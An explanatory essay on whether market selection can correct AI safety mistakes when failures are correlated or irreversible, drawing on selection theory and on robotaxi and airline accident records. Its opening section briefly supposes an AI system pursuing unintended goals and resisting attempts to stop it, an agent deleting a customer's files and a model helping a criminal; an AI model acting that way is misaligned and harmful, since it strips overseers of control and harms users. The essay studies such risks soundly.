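# Can market selection correct AI safety mistakes when failures are correlated or irreversible?

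## How is a market supposed to correct mistakes by eliminating firms?

Market selection is the process by which firms with good results grow while those with bad results shrink or leave the market. As successful firms take up more of an industry, its average practice moves toward theirs, even if no manager changes their mind. Economists have used this idea since the middle of the twentieth century to explain why businesses run by fallible people who cannot see the future so often behave sensibly. It also offers a reason for hope about artificial intelligence (AI), because if companies that handle safety badly lose money and customers, careful ones should eventually make up most of the industry.

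Whether that hope is sound depends a good deal on how AI companies fail. A few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, supply base models, which are large trained models that many other products and models are built on. A flaw in a base model can carry over into everything built on it. An AI agent might delete a customer's files, a model might help a criminal break into a bank, or a system might pursue a goal its developers never intended and resist attempts to stop it. Many failures would hurt one company and its customers. Some would be correlated, meaning they affect several firms or systems together more often than chance would produce. A few might be irreversible, so that no later action could undo the harm, whatever happened to the company that caused it.

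### The argument from survival

Economists developed the selection argument with more ordinary matters in mind, such as prices and wages. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Armen Alchian (1950) argued that firms cannot simply choose the most profitable action, as textbooks assume. Under uncertainty, each action has a range of possible outcomes, and these ranges overlap. A manager can prefer one range to another but cannot know in advance which action will be most profitable. Alchian therefore focused on what happens to firms rather than what their managers intend. Firms that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whether they reached their policies by reasoning, habit or luck.

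Alchian illustrated this with travellers who set out from Chicago on roads they choose at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be a few hours later, even though none of the travellers knows. If the stations move to another road, the traffic moves too, without any traveller changing course, because people stranded on the new road can drive again and people on the old one run out of petrol. The process needs only enough variety among the travellers for someone to be on the right road.

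The claim is only that surviving firms are better than their actual rivals. Alchian compared them to the winner of a race, who takes the prize "even if all the competitors loaf". Similarly, the most careful AI developer in a careless industry could prosper while taking far less care than the hazard requires. Alchian also thought luck played a large part in survival. In an example he used, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand years if heirs took over the game. A firm's long life, like an AI company's clean safety record, is therefore weak evidence of skill until one knows how many firms started and what risks they ran.

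Two later economists drew stronger conclusions from the argument. Enke (1951), in *On maximizing profits*, held that where firms compete actively, only those that have "almost or completely" found their best position, by luck or by skill, survive in the long run, so an economist can predict as if every firm knew how to maximize its long-run profits. Milton Friedman (1953) used the argument to defend economic method against critics who complained that real managers do not calculate as the theory supposes. He replied that firms whose conduct happens to match informed profit maximization gain resources and expand, while the rest lose resources, so the assumption can be false as a description of how managers think and still yield good predictions. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, point out that Friedman's version, unlike Alchian's, requires some firms to maximize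 profits already, because selection can only work on behaviour that some firm shows.

Alchian's and Friedman's versions of the argument have never been fully reconciled. Evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximization both claim Alchian's paper as their own, according to the history *One analogy can hide another* (2009). Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, defend it as a way to make useful predictions about firms whose managers are not rational maximizers. Dosi and Winter (2000), in *Interpreting Economic Change*, are more skeptical of Friedman and treat his "as if" as a daring conjecture about where some unspecified process would end up. The difference matters a lot for safety. On Friedman's reading, one might take the practices of the leading AI companies to be roughly right because those companies have survived, while Alchian's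 reading supports only the conclusion that they have done better so far than others that tried.

Market selection also requires some way for losses to remove a firm, and Blume and Easley describe two. A firm that funds its operations from past profits eventually runs out of money, and a firm that depends on investors finds that they will not put in more. The second is less reliable because investors with mistaken expectations may keep a badly run firm alive, and its survival then depends on whether they go broke themselves. Frontier developers raise very large sums from outside, so they depend partly on investors' expectations.

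### Selection is different from learning and regulation

When people say "the market" taught a company a lesson, they could mean selection or learning. Selection, in Dosi and Winter's account, concerns firms' market shares, profits and chances of survival. A firm learns when the people who run it change its practice after its own or a competitor's mistake, which can happen without any firm going out of business.

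Alchian gives an example that isolates the effect of selection. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman truthfully tells a surveyor that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used less labour now have lower costs than the others, so they survive more often, and the average firm ends up using less labour even though no firm has changed.

Alchian did not think that real firms behave so passively, and added two forms of learning. One is imitation, in which managers copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, which may or may not be the cause of their success. The other is trial and error, which he was pessimistic about. It can lead a firm to the best practice only if the firm can tell a success from a failure and each small step toward that practice is also an improvement. He pictured a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can crawl to the top of one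 rock but may never reach the top of the mound, because it would first have to go down. A changing environment makes trial and error even harder, because a firm can no longer compare this year's results with last year's. AI developers face much the same problem, since a precaution's success with one model may be weak evidence that it will work for a successor with new abilities.

Regulation is a third process. A government that makes every developer test its models before release raises average caution without shrinking any firm or waiting for any to learn. So a safe industry is not by itself evidence that selection made it safe. Regulation can also strengthen selection by fining careless firms or making them compensate their victims.

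Market selection in ordinary industries is weaker than the theory predicts. *Theories of market selection* (Fontanelli, 2023) surveys attempts to measure it, most of which take productivity as the quality that markets reward. Large productivity gaps between firms last for years. An industry's average productivity grows mainly through improvement inside firms and through the entry and exit of firms, while the shift of market share from less productive firms to more productive ones plays a marginal role. Some of this may be due to bad measurement. Official statistics can group violin makers with guitar makers, who hardly compete, and studies of single sectors have sometimes found stronger effects. But productivity directly affects a firm's costs and safety usually does not, so we should not assume that markets select strongly for safety when they select only weakly for productivity.

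### What selection does to average caution

Economists borrowed the standard formula for selection from biology, where it goes by the name of the replicator equation. In words, a firm's market share grows in proportion to its fitness minus the average fitness of the industry. Fitness here means the rate at which a firm, or a way of running firms, grows relative to its competitors; in practice researchers stand in for it with something they can measure, such as productivity. In the form that Fontanelli gives,

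*s*′ = *s* × [1 + χ(*a* − *ā*)/*ā*]

where *s* is the firm's share now, *s*′ its share in the next period, *a* its measured fitness, *ā* the average over all firms weighted by their shares, and χ (the Greek letter chi) the strength of competition. Take a firm with 20% of the market and fitness 10% above average. If χ is 0.5, its share grows by 5%, to 21%.

Caution does not appear in this formula at all, and can only come in through its effect on growth. Write *c* for a firm's caution and *g* for the proportional change in its share. Shares always add up to one, so the gains and losses cancel, and a line of algebra gives the change that selection makes in average caution:

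change in average *c* = sum of *s* × *g* × *c* over all firms = covariance of *c* and *g*

The covariance is positive when more cautious firms tend to grow faster, negative when they tend to grow slower, and zero when caution and growth are unrelated, so selection raises average caution only in the first case. Metcalfe (1994), in *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process*, based an analysis of competing firms on this kind of relation, named after the biologist Ronald Fisher. It implies that average productivity improves in proportion to the variance in productivity among firms. Selection cannot change average productivity if all firms are equally productive, or average caution if all are equally cautious.

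For example, three firms of equal size might have accident rates of 1, 1 and 4 per decade, an average of 2. If the third has an accident and loses half its business while the others stay the same size, the sizes become 1, 1 and ½, and the size-weighted average falls to (1 + 1 + 2)/2.5 = 1.6. The industry is safer because the dangerous firm now makes up less of it, even though no firm has become more careful.

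Learning would lower the average further. If the third firm also became alarmed and cut its accident rate to 1, the average would fall to 1. Of the total drop of 1.0, selection would account for 0.4 and learning for 0.6. *Population Thinking, Price's Equation and the Analysis of Economic Evolution* recommends this accounting method, which goes back to the theorist George Price, for separating the effect of selection from the effect of changes within firms.

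Selection can also misfire with the same three firms. If accidents strike independently, the first one has a 2 in 6 chance of hitting a careful firm, and if that firm loses half its business, the average rises to 2.2. The expected average after one accident is 1.8, which is an improvement, but one time in three the accident makes the average worse. If a single event instead halves all three firms at once, their shares do not change and the average stays at 2, however great the damage.

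Many traits besides caution affect a firm's growth. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe call it "confounded selection" when traits interact so that a model with a single trait gets the direction or speed of change wrong. A developer that skips tests, for example, may release products earlier. If the third firm grows by half each year while the other two stay the same size, and its accident comes after two years, its size is 2.25 before the accident and 1.125 after it. The average accident rate is then 2.08, higher than at the start, even though the accident halved the careless firm's size, as before.

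### Five conditions for AI safety

For market selection to correct the safety mistakes of AI companies, five things have to hold:

1. The firms differ in judgement about safety.
2. Bad judgement produces losses soon enough.
3. The losses fall on the firm that erred.
4. Other firms survive.
5. Their better practice spreads.

The list sets demanding conditions for selection to correct a particular kind of mistake. "Soon enough" means that losses must arrive before the careless firm has outgrown its rivals, as in the example just given, and before the harm that everyone wanted to avoid. "Spreads" can mean that the surviving firms expand or that newcomers adopt their methods. If established rivals copy those methods, that is learning rather than selection, though the rivals may have chosen whom to copy by seeing which firms survived.

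Correlated failure most directly threatens the condition that other firms survive. If several developers rely on the same flawed method, the event that exposes the flaw may damage all of them at once, leaving no better-run firms to take the business. The first condition often fails too, since companies that fail in the same way may have made the same judgement. Even when firms survive, the careful ones must keep more of their business than the careless one. The three firms that each lost half their business all survived, but the average did not change because they all shrank by the same proportion.

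Irreversible failures can make market selection act too late, because a firm shrinks only after its mistake has led to losses. When the harm is limited, those losses come early enough to protect the next customers, but when the harm cannot be undone, they come only with the disaster. Correction would then have to come from smaller, earlier losses, and whether a careless firm suffers any depends on whether its small and large failures have a common cause. In the extreme case, where a failure destroys the market itself, the conditions about survival and spread fail too.

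An AI failure can be correlated or irreversible without being both. A fault that makes thousands of chatbots give wrong answers on the same day is correlated but quite reversible. If one company's model helped someone start a pandemic, the deaths would be irreversible, even though only that company's model had failed and every other developer stayed in business.

The condition that losses fall on the firm that erred can fail even in an ordinary accident. Economists call a cost that falls on people other than the firm and its customers an externality. A company has reason to avoid such a cost only to the extent that courts, regulators or public anger make it pay. Bankruptcy limits how much it pays, since a firm cannot lose more than it has.

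### Why some people expect markets to cope

Friedrich Hayek's 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002) defends competition as a way to discover facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. Firms make plans, and disappointing results in the market show where those plans were wrong. Hayek compared this to negative feedback, which is how a thermostat corrects the temperature of a room that has become too warm.

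The argument is strong for AI safety because nobody knows today which methods of training, testing and monitoring work best. A regulator who prescribed one method for everyone would be guessing, and would prevent firms from showing how well other methods work. Hayek also argued that we should judge the market against what other available methods could achieve, not against an unattainable ideal. By that standard, someone who lists the failings of market selection must also explain who would do better, and with what knowledge.

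Yet parts of the same lecture weaken this use of it. Hayek distinguished the temporary, local facts that competition uncovers, such as who wants what and who can supply it cheaply, from the general facts that science looks for. Whether a training method reliably yields a model that obeys its operators seems to be a general fact, and sales figures are a poor way to discover it. He also held that competition improves the prospects of unspecified people but cannot promise any particular outcome. That is usually acceptable, but someone worried about catastrophe wants the particular outcome that none occurs, and a better range of products would not make up for one. The economist Ulrich Witt (2013) notes in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* that Hayek's followers claim competition both uses knowledge already scattered through society and creates new knowledge through innovation.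 In AI, that innovation is also the source of new hazards.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades and that people and organizations will stay in control of it. They conclude that accidents, misuse and misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions) call for different remedies than they would if superintelligence were on its way. In remarks that O'Reilly published, Narayanan said that safety is "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions" and needs no extraordinary step such as a pause in AI development. As Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarizes their view, market incentives can line up with safety in aviation and self-driving cars, where people can trace a harm to its cause and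 the law makes someone liable for it, but social media shows that incentives can fail to do so without those conditions. Tracing harm and assigning liability are practical ways to make losses fall on the firm that erred.

In the historical pattern they describe, much of the correction comes from the state. According to the journalist Derek Thompson, they say new technologies normally go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up. That is a reasonable expectation for most AI products, but it depends on the chaos being survivable and on regulation having time to catch up. Slow adoption helps less than it seems to, because a model can do damage during its developer's own tests, before it has any customers.

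Even a convinced free-marketeer can accept the strongest reply to the optimists, because it starts from Adam Smith. Smith's baker makes good bread out of self-interest, and the customers benefit. If the bakery is noisy, the neighbours can bargain with the baker or move. If it pollutes the air of a whole city, bargaining is hopeless, but the city government can measure and limit the pollution. If the pollution spreads across the world, governments have to agree on limits, and they are much worse at this. The remedy is weaker still if the benefits come now and the damage later, if experts disagree about whether there will be any damage, or if few politicians can follow the dispute. The risk of a catastrophe from very capable AI has all of these features, and the profits are large enough to draw in everyone who can compete.

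Under such conditions, the problem can arise without bad judgement. Every developer might see the danger and gladly give up some wealth to reduce it, yet still have reason to press on, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others. An employee who resigns in protest is replaced by someone who may be almost as good. Market selection would then work against caution, because cautious firms would shrink.

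Smith also remarked that people in the same trade seldom meet without the conversation ending in a plan to raise prices. Competition law exists to stop such plans, but a government might want to make an exception and let the leading AI developers agree to go more slowly. That would raise their profits, reduce innovation, and leave a few companies with a great deal of power. If they also agreed on common safety methods, they would remove the variation among firms that selection depends on in Alchian's account.

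## Where have accidents driven careless firms out of business?

Robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, are probably the closest thing so far to market selection on AI safety. Uber and Cruise, two of the best-funded American developers, each had a serious accident and later left the business, while Waymo, a sister company of Google, now carries passengers in several cities. Airlines are an older example, and economists have measured how much a crash costs the airline that had it. Accidents should be most likely to drive out careless firms in industries like these, where passengers can easily switch to a competitor.

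### Uber and Cruise

In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking away from the road. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state, and the company did not resume self-driving tests on public roads for about nine months. In December 2020 Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora and invested $400 million in the start-up.

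The crash set Uber's self-driving programme back, but the timing makes it hard to show that the crash caused the sale. In April 2019, a year after Herzberg's death, Toyota, Denso and SoftBank knew about it and still agreed to invest $1 billion in the unit, at a valuation of $7.25 billion. By the time of the sale, the pandemic had sharply reduced demand for Uber's rides, and the company was getting rid of businesses that lost money. Many of Uber's engineers also moved to Aurora, so their methods survived the sale.

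Cruise, which belonged mostly to General Motors (GM), is a better case. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked too late and struck her. Its laser sensors had last detected only her raised leg, and its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet. The engineering firm Exponent, whose analysis Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting her. But an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and stayed put.

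Cruise handled the aftermath badly. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose investigation is in the same filing, more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next morning. Executives were preoccupied with news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. In most briefings they played a video of the accident, or tried to over a poor internet connection, and waited for questions instead of mentioning the dragging. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, learned of it from another agency. Quinn Emanuel found poor judgement but no proof that anyone meant to deceive, though the firm worked for Cruise and GM and interviewed no regulators. Cruise later agreed to pay a $500,000 fine for lying about the accident, according to AP's *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise*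 (2024).

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two reasons: the cars were unsafe, and the company had misrepresented safety information. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". InsideEVs reported that after an earlier collision with a fire truck, the DMV had only asked Cruise to halve its fleet. The October injury was worse, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the failure to disclose contributed a good deal to the suspension.

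Cruise learned from the collision within weeks. It stopped its driverless service in every city, recalled 950 driving systems, laid off 24% of its staff, and wrote a software update that, by its own account, would have kept the car still after the collision.

### Who closed Cruise?

GM's executives insisted for more than a year that the robotaxis would return, according to the journalist Jessica Mathews (2024). GM stopped funding them in December 2024, having invested more than $10 billion since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). GM (2024) blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and did not mention the accident in its announcement.

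Customers had very little to do with the end of Cruise's robotaxi business. Riders in San Francisco had three weeks after the accident to leave Cruise before the DMV took its cars off the road, and for most of that time they did not know that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian. Fines and compensation also had little effect. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* repeats reports that Cruise paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million. Even with the fine, that is little more than 1% of the $1 billion or more that GM expected to save each year by restructuring Cruise.

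The delay cost Cruise the most, because it kept spending for fourteen months with almost no driverless service to sell while Waymo expanded. GM, as an investor, made the final decision, as the theory allows, but the regulator and Cruise's own conduct had created much of the situation GM was reacting to. GM might have given up even without the accident, since Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint robotaxi venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without a comparable one.

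The firm that lost also may not have been the more dangerous one. According to Cruise, the accident was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. At the human crash rates Waymo uses for comparison, human drivers would injure one or two pedestrians over that distance. Based on one injury, Cruise's cars could have been much safer than human drivers or somewhat more dangerous. A better estimate would compare all of Cruise's crashes with the miles its cars drove, but the law did not require Cruise to publish its mileage.

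### Waymo's record

Waymo, the survivor, does seem to be safe, at least on ordinary streets. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The company adjusts for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive and for injury crashes that people never report to the police, but it acknowledges that no such comparison is perfect.

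*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar result. Its researchers took the crash reports that companies must send to the federal government and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo because no other company volunteered its driverless mileage.

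Waymo has also prospered commercially. It gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). This success is consistent with selection favouring caution, but it is weak evidence that caution was the reason, because Waymo also had an early start and a very rich parent company, Alphabet, which could have kept a less careful firm going for years.

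The record also leaves out freeways. In November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Three cars had driven into closed construction zones and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reported that Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Federal regulators had opened a separate inquiry that month into how its cars behave around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane problem, so the DMV stepped in before riders had suffered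 any loss that might have sent them to a competitor.

### What a crash costs an airline

Airlines are a fairer test of customers' power, because after most crashes the airline keeps flying and passengers can choose whether to avoid it. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, point out that airlines can insure against most of the direct costs of an accident but not against losing passengers, so any market penalty for carelessness should come mainly through lower demand. They compared demand after crashes with its expected level and found little or no drop before the United States deregulated air travel in 1978, and only weak signs of one afterwards.

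Airlines' share prices did fall by a statistically significant amount after accidents. In *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, Moses and Savage compare the average loss of $4.5 million with a temporary loss of demand worth about 15% of a month's revenue, or $40 million for an average jet airline. The two figures are compatible if investors expected passengers to return soon and if airlines save some costs by carrying fewer passengers.

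Either way, the penalty is small next to the harm, as Borenstein and Zimmerman stress. As an illustration, if a crash killed 100 people and each life were valued at $2 million, a low figure even then, the deaths alone would cost $200 million, more than forty times the average fall in the airline's value. Liability insurance covers part of that sum, but it helps selection only if insurers then charge the careless airline more. If they instead raise premiums for the whole industry, the crash also raises rivals' costs, which leaves the careless airline at less of a disadvantage.

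The penalty depends on what people can infer from a crash about the next flight. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, separated crashes that were the airline's fault from those that were not, and found a significant fall in share prices only when the airline was to blame. Market selection needs this pattern, since punishing airlines for bad luck would do nothing for safety. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, studied aircraft manufacturers and found an average loss of $21.3 million after fatal crashes that cast doubt on the structure of the aircraft. Chalk could not attribute all of it to regulation or lawsuits, so market forces probably played some part. The loss is almost five times the airline figure, though the firms and samples differ. It might be larger because a weak wing may be present in every aircraft of the same model, and because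 the buyers are airlines, which know a lot about aircraft and expect to buy more.

Some researchers doubt that these losses make flying safer. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, also found large movements in share prices after accidents, but attributed them to investors who treat airline shares as short-term bets. They concluded that the losses give airlines no direct motive to improve. The economist Ian Savage observes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, even though it is arguably the most important quality they offer. Less profitable airlines tend to have more accidents, particularly the smaller ones, so a crash that weakens an airline financially without closing it may put its later passengers in more danger.

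Deregulation abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled fares and routes, but it did not leave safety to the market. The Federal Aviation Administration went on setting safety rules, as the Cato Institute notes. Those rules require every airline to meet a minimum standard, which narrows the differences in safety between airlines.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

Banning driverless cars after Herzberg's death would have been a mistake if Waymo's figures are roughly right. The company estimates that its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Under a ban, most of those injuries would have happened, and no one would have blamed the ban for them.

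*Searching for Safety* (1988), by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, makes the general case for trial and error over "trial without error", a policy of forbidding anything new until its backers can show that it will do no harm. Nobody can meet that standard, because the things that make people safer also carry dangers. A new drug may poison some patients and save many more. Banning it prevents the poisonings, which everyone would have seen, but causes deaths that hardly anyone will notice. The ban also prevents people from learning how to use the drug more safely.

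Wildavsky's second argument is that money spent on preventing a predicted danger is wasted if the prediction is wrong, whereas wealth, knowledge and spare capacity help against dangers that nobody predicted. He calls the first approach anticipation and the second resilience, which means learning from errors and recovering in better shape. *Risks in the Modern World*, an account of these ideas by the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, concludes from them that safety regulations should at least save more people than they kill.

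The argument works only if people can recover from the errors. Wildavsky thought resilience was usually better, but he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Ten years earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had written more explicitly in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that we would need to "anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover" where the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe. The errors must therefore be both small and separate, because a thousand small trials of the same flawed software can amount to one large trial.

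People can accept all of this and still disagree about AI, because they disagree about whether its worst errors would be recoverable. Anticipation also requires someone to identify the dangerous trials in advance, and Wildavsky's doubts about prediction apply there too. His argument is as much about learning as about selection.

### Why these industries could correct their mistakes

Robotaxis and airlines come close to meeting the five conditions for selection, largely because of the nature of transport. A robotaxi company makes tens of thousands of trips a day, so a bad practice has many chances to cause a scrape or a wrong turn before it kills anyone. Most of the company's accidents are easy to notice and can be traced. Nine cameras on the Cruise car recorded its accident, and airliners carry flight recorders to help investigators trace theirs.

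Even so, people outside the company could learn what had happened largely because the law gave them access. California has required companies that test driverless cars to report their crashes since 2014, and the federal government has since 2021. Waymo and the IIHS used the federal reports in their comparisons. When Cruise could choose what to show, it gave journalists a video that ended before the dragging.

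Regulators also imposed most of the penalty on Cruise. The suspension of its permit cost it far more than the fine or the injured woman's compensation, and applied only to the company that had erred, so its competitor could keep operating. The market did penalize airlines for accidents, but only slightly, and the main safeguard was rules that applied to every airline.

The damage was also limited. A plane crash may kill several hundred people, but the other airlines fly the next day and their passengers are no worse off. When Cruise's cars disappeared from San Francisco, Waymo was already driving there and could take over the riders. Neither industry has had an accident that wiped out competitors and customers along with the firm responsible.

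## When does market selection keep the wrong firms?

An industry can end up with the wrong survivors even when each firm bears its own losses. Since the 1960s, economists have found quite a few conditions under which inefficient, unskilled or badly informed firms outlast better ones. Their models are mostly about profit, so a result carries over to AI safety only if safety affects a developer's growth in much the same way as profit does.

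### What the original model assumed

The economist Sidney Winter turned Friedman's argument into a formal model, which he later developed with Richard Nelson. In the model, firms grow by reinvesting their profits, so those that maximize profit grow fastest and eventually make up nearly the whole industry. Blume and Easley note in their 2007 survey that prices in the model are fixed and every firm has the same technology, so one way of running a firm is always best.

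Selection can spread a practice only if the firms that follow it keep doing so as they grow. Suppose an AI developer tests its models carefully, prospers, and then cuts its testing staff. Because the developer has grown, its weaker testing now affects more customers.

Nelson and Winter themselves also warned that the ranking of practices by profit "may not be invariant with respect to market conditions". They added that a firm whose methods work well only on a large scale may, before it has time to grow, lose to firms whose methods suit a small scale. Safety work could have this problem, because a good set of tests costs about the same whether a developer has ten thousand customers or a hundred million.

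### Why a profit-maximizing firm goes bankrupt

In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) added chance to Friedman's argument and reached almost the opposite conclusion. Their firm's capital grows with its earnings, which vary randomly around an average, and shrinks when the owner takes money out. The firm goes bankrupt when its capital reaches zero. Profit here means the expected total of what the owner takes out, counting later dollars for less than earlier ones.

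Consider a firm whose owner takes out a constant amount. If it earns *m* a year on average with variance *s*, pays out *w*, and starts with capital *y*, then as long as *m* is larger than *w*,

chance of surviving forever = 1 − exp(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*)

Suppose a firm's earnings average $10 million a year with a standard deviation of $10 million, and the owner takes out $8 million a year. If the firm starts with $50 million, it has an 86% chance of never going bankrupt, and starting with $100 million raises the chance to 98%. But if the owner takes out the full $10 million every year, the firm is certain to go bankrupt eventually.

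An owner who wants the most profit instead takes out all capital above a certain level and none below it. Extra capital protects the firm against a run of losses, but each extra dollar adds less protection than the last, and above that level the owner gains more by taking a dollar out than by leaving it in. The firm's reserves therefore never grow past this level, and each time they fall from it, there is some chance that losses will continue until nothing is left. If that chance were 1%, the firm would have a 37% chance of surviving a hundred such falls and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving a thousand.

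Owners who do not maximize profit can still attract investors if their firms are productive enough to pay the going return. The most productive firms can pay that return and have money left over, which their owners can leave in the business. Dutta and Radner prove that if new firms behave in sufficiently varied ways, then after a long time practically none of the surviving firms will be profit maximizers.

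The theorem shows only that the expected time to failure is finite, so "a long time" could be very long. The model also rules out a rescue by new investors, which is a real possibility for a frontier developer. Still, it gives some reason to expect survivors to be financially prudent, with larger reserves than their shareholders would like. That prudence need not extend to harm to other people. The profit maximizer in the model also becomes less careful as it gets richer. When its capital is close to zero, it chooses the activities with the best average earnings relative to their variance, but near the barrier it chooses those with the highest average earnings, however risky.

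### How changing prices can protect inefficient firms

*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) again leaves out chance but lets prices respond to what firms produce. Each firm has one owner, who must pay for its inputs out of earlier revenue. The result partly supports Friedman, because among firms with the same technology and equally patient owners, a firm that maximizes profit drives out those that do not. Patience matters because an owner who saves more can outgrow a rival who runs a better firm but spends the proceeds.

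Market selection can fail when firms make different goods that people want in nearly fixed proportions, such as left and right shoes. Suppose one firm makes mostly left shoes and another mostly right shoes. If the left-shoe firm grows too large, there are too many left shoes, their price collapses and the firm shrinks. Then there are too many right shoes, their price collapses and the right-shoe firm shrinks. This cycle can continue forever without reaching the efficient mix.

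Blume and Easley then added two less efficient firms. In terms of shoes, one unit of input produces:

| Firm | Left shoes | Right shoes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.05 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A and B together can always do better than C or D. If A gets 26% of the input and B gets 74%, they make 0.3 left shoes and 0.76 right shoes, which beats D. Yet if people are strict enough about the proportion of left to right shoes, A and B both disappear, and only the inefficient firms remain. Price swings hurt specialists most. A firm that gains 50% in one period and loses 50% in the next ends with 75% of its starting capital, while a firm that sells some of each shoe has steadier returns.

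If A and B merged, the combined firm could divide its capital sensibly and would drive out the other two firms. But a newcomer with A's technology could not establish itself alone. In Blume and Easley's simulations, it lost all its capital, even when it started with a third of the industry's total.

This requires buyers to have an extreme taste for fixed proportions. A and B both vanish only if a 10% change in the relative price of the two shoes changes the proportions people buy by little more than 1%. The endless cycles are easier to produce, beginning when the same price change shifts those proportions by about 4%. So the example proves that selection can favour inefficient firms, but not that it is likely to. The more useful lesson for AI is that how much a practice earns can depend on what rivals are doing. A reputation for careful testing may bring in a lot of business just after a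 rival's accident, but very little when no firm has had one for years.

A capital market would let investors move their money to A and B, but that may not solve the problem. If every investor forecasts correctly, they never fund an inefficient firm, so selection has none to remove.

Blume and Easley give an example in which an investor who forecasts badly keeps an inefficient firm going indefinitely. This investor always puts 87.5% of their money into an efficient firm and the rest into a firm that produces 20% less than it could. A second investor forecasts the prices that would hold if everyone were sensible, so they make no allowance for the first investor's mistakes. The second investor takes over the market only if they start with more than 99.94% of the wealth. Blume and Easley chose the second investor's rule for dividing money between firms to produce this result, and under some other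 rules the second investor always wins. An investor who did allow for other people's mistakes would also win in their examples, but Blume and Easley think it unreasonable to assume that such an investor exists.

### When do accurate beliefs win?

Whether accurate investors take over depends a good deal on what they can trade. Economists call markets complete if, for every possible event, people can buy a contract that pays out only if that event happens. Suppose the only uncertainty is whether a company will have a major accident this year. Markets are complete if people can buy one contract that pays $1 if there is an accident and another that pays $1 if there isn't. If they can buy only shares in the company, markets are incomplete, because nobody can buy a contract that pays only if there is an accident.

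Suppose two groups of traders have equal wealth. One correctly puts the chance of an accident at 10%, and the other puts it at 2%. If both divide their money between the two contracts in proportion to their beliefs, the accident contract costs 6 cents. In a year without an accident, the accurate group's share of the wealth falls from 50% to 48%. After an accident, it rises from 50% to 83%. The accurate group's gains eventually outweigh its losses, but this may take a long time if accidents are rare.

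Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, studied a much more general economy, in which traders also choose how much to save. If markets are complete, the traders are equally patient and some of them have accurate beliefs, then only traders with accurate beliefs keep any wealth in the long run. Blume and Easley extended the result in 2006 to a broad class of economies with complete markets. In their survey, they explain that traders with different beliefs expect different histories. Someone who expects an accident every fifty years thinks a long run of accidents every ten years is practically impossible, and will willingly sell any claim to wealth in that event. If accidents do keep happening every ten years, the buyer of those claims ends up with all the wealth.

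Under these conditions, traders' attitudes to risk don't affect who survives, but their patience does. A trader who cares more about the future can therefore survive with less accurate beliefs.

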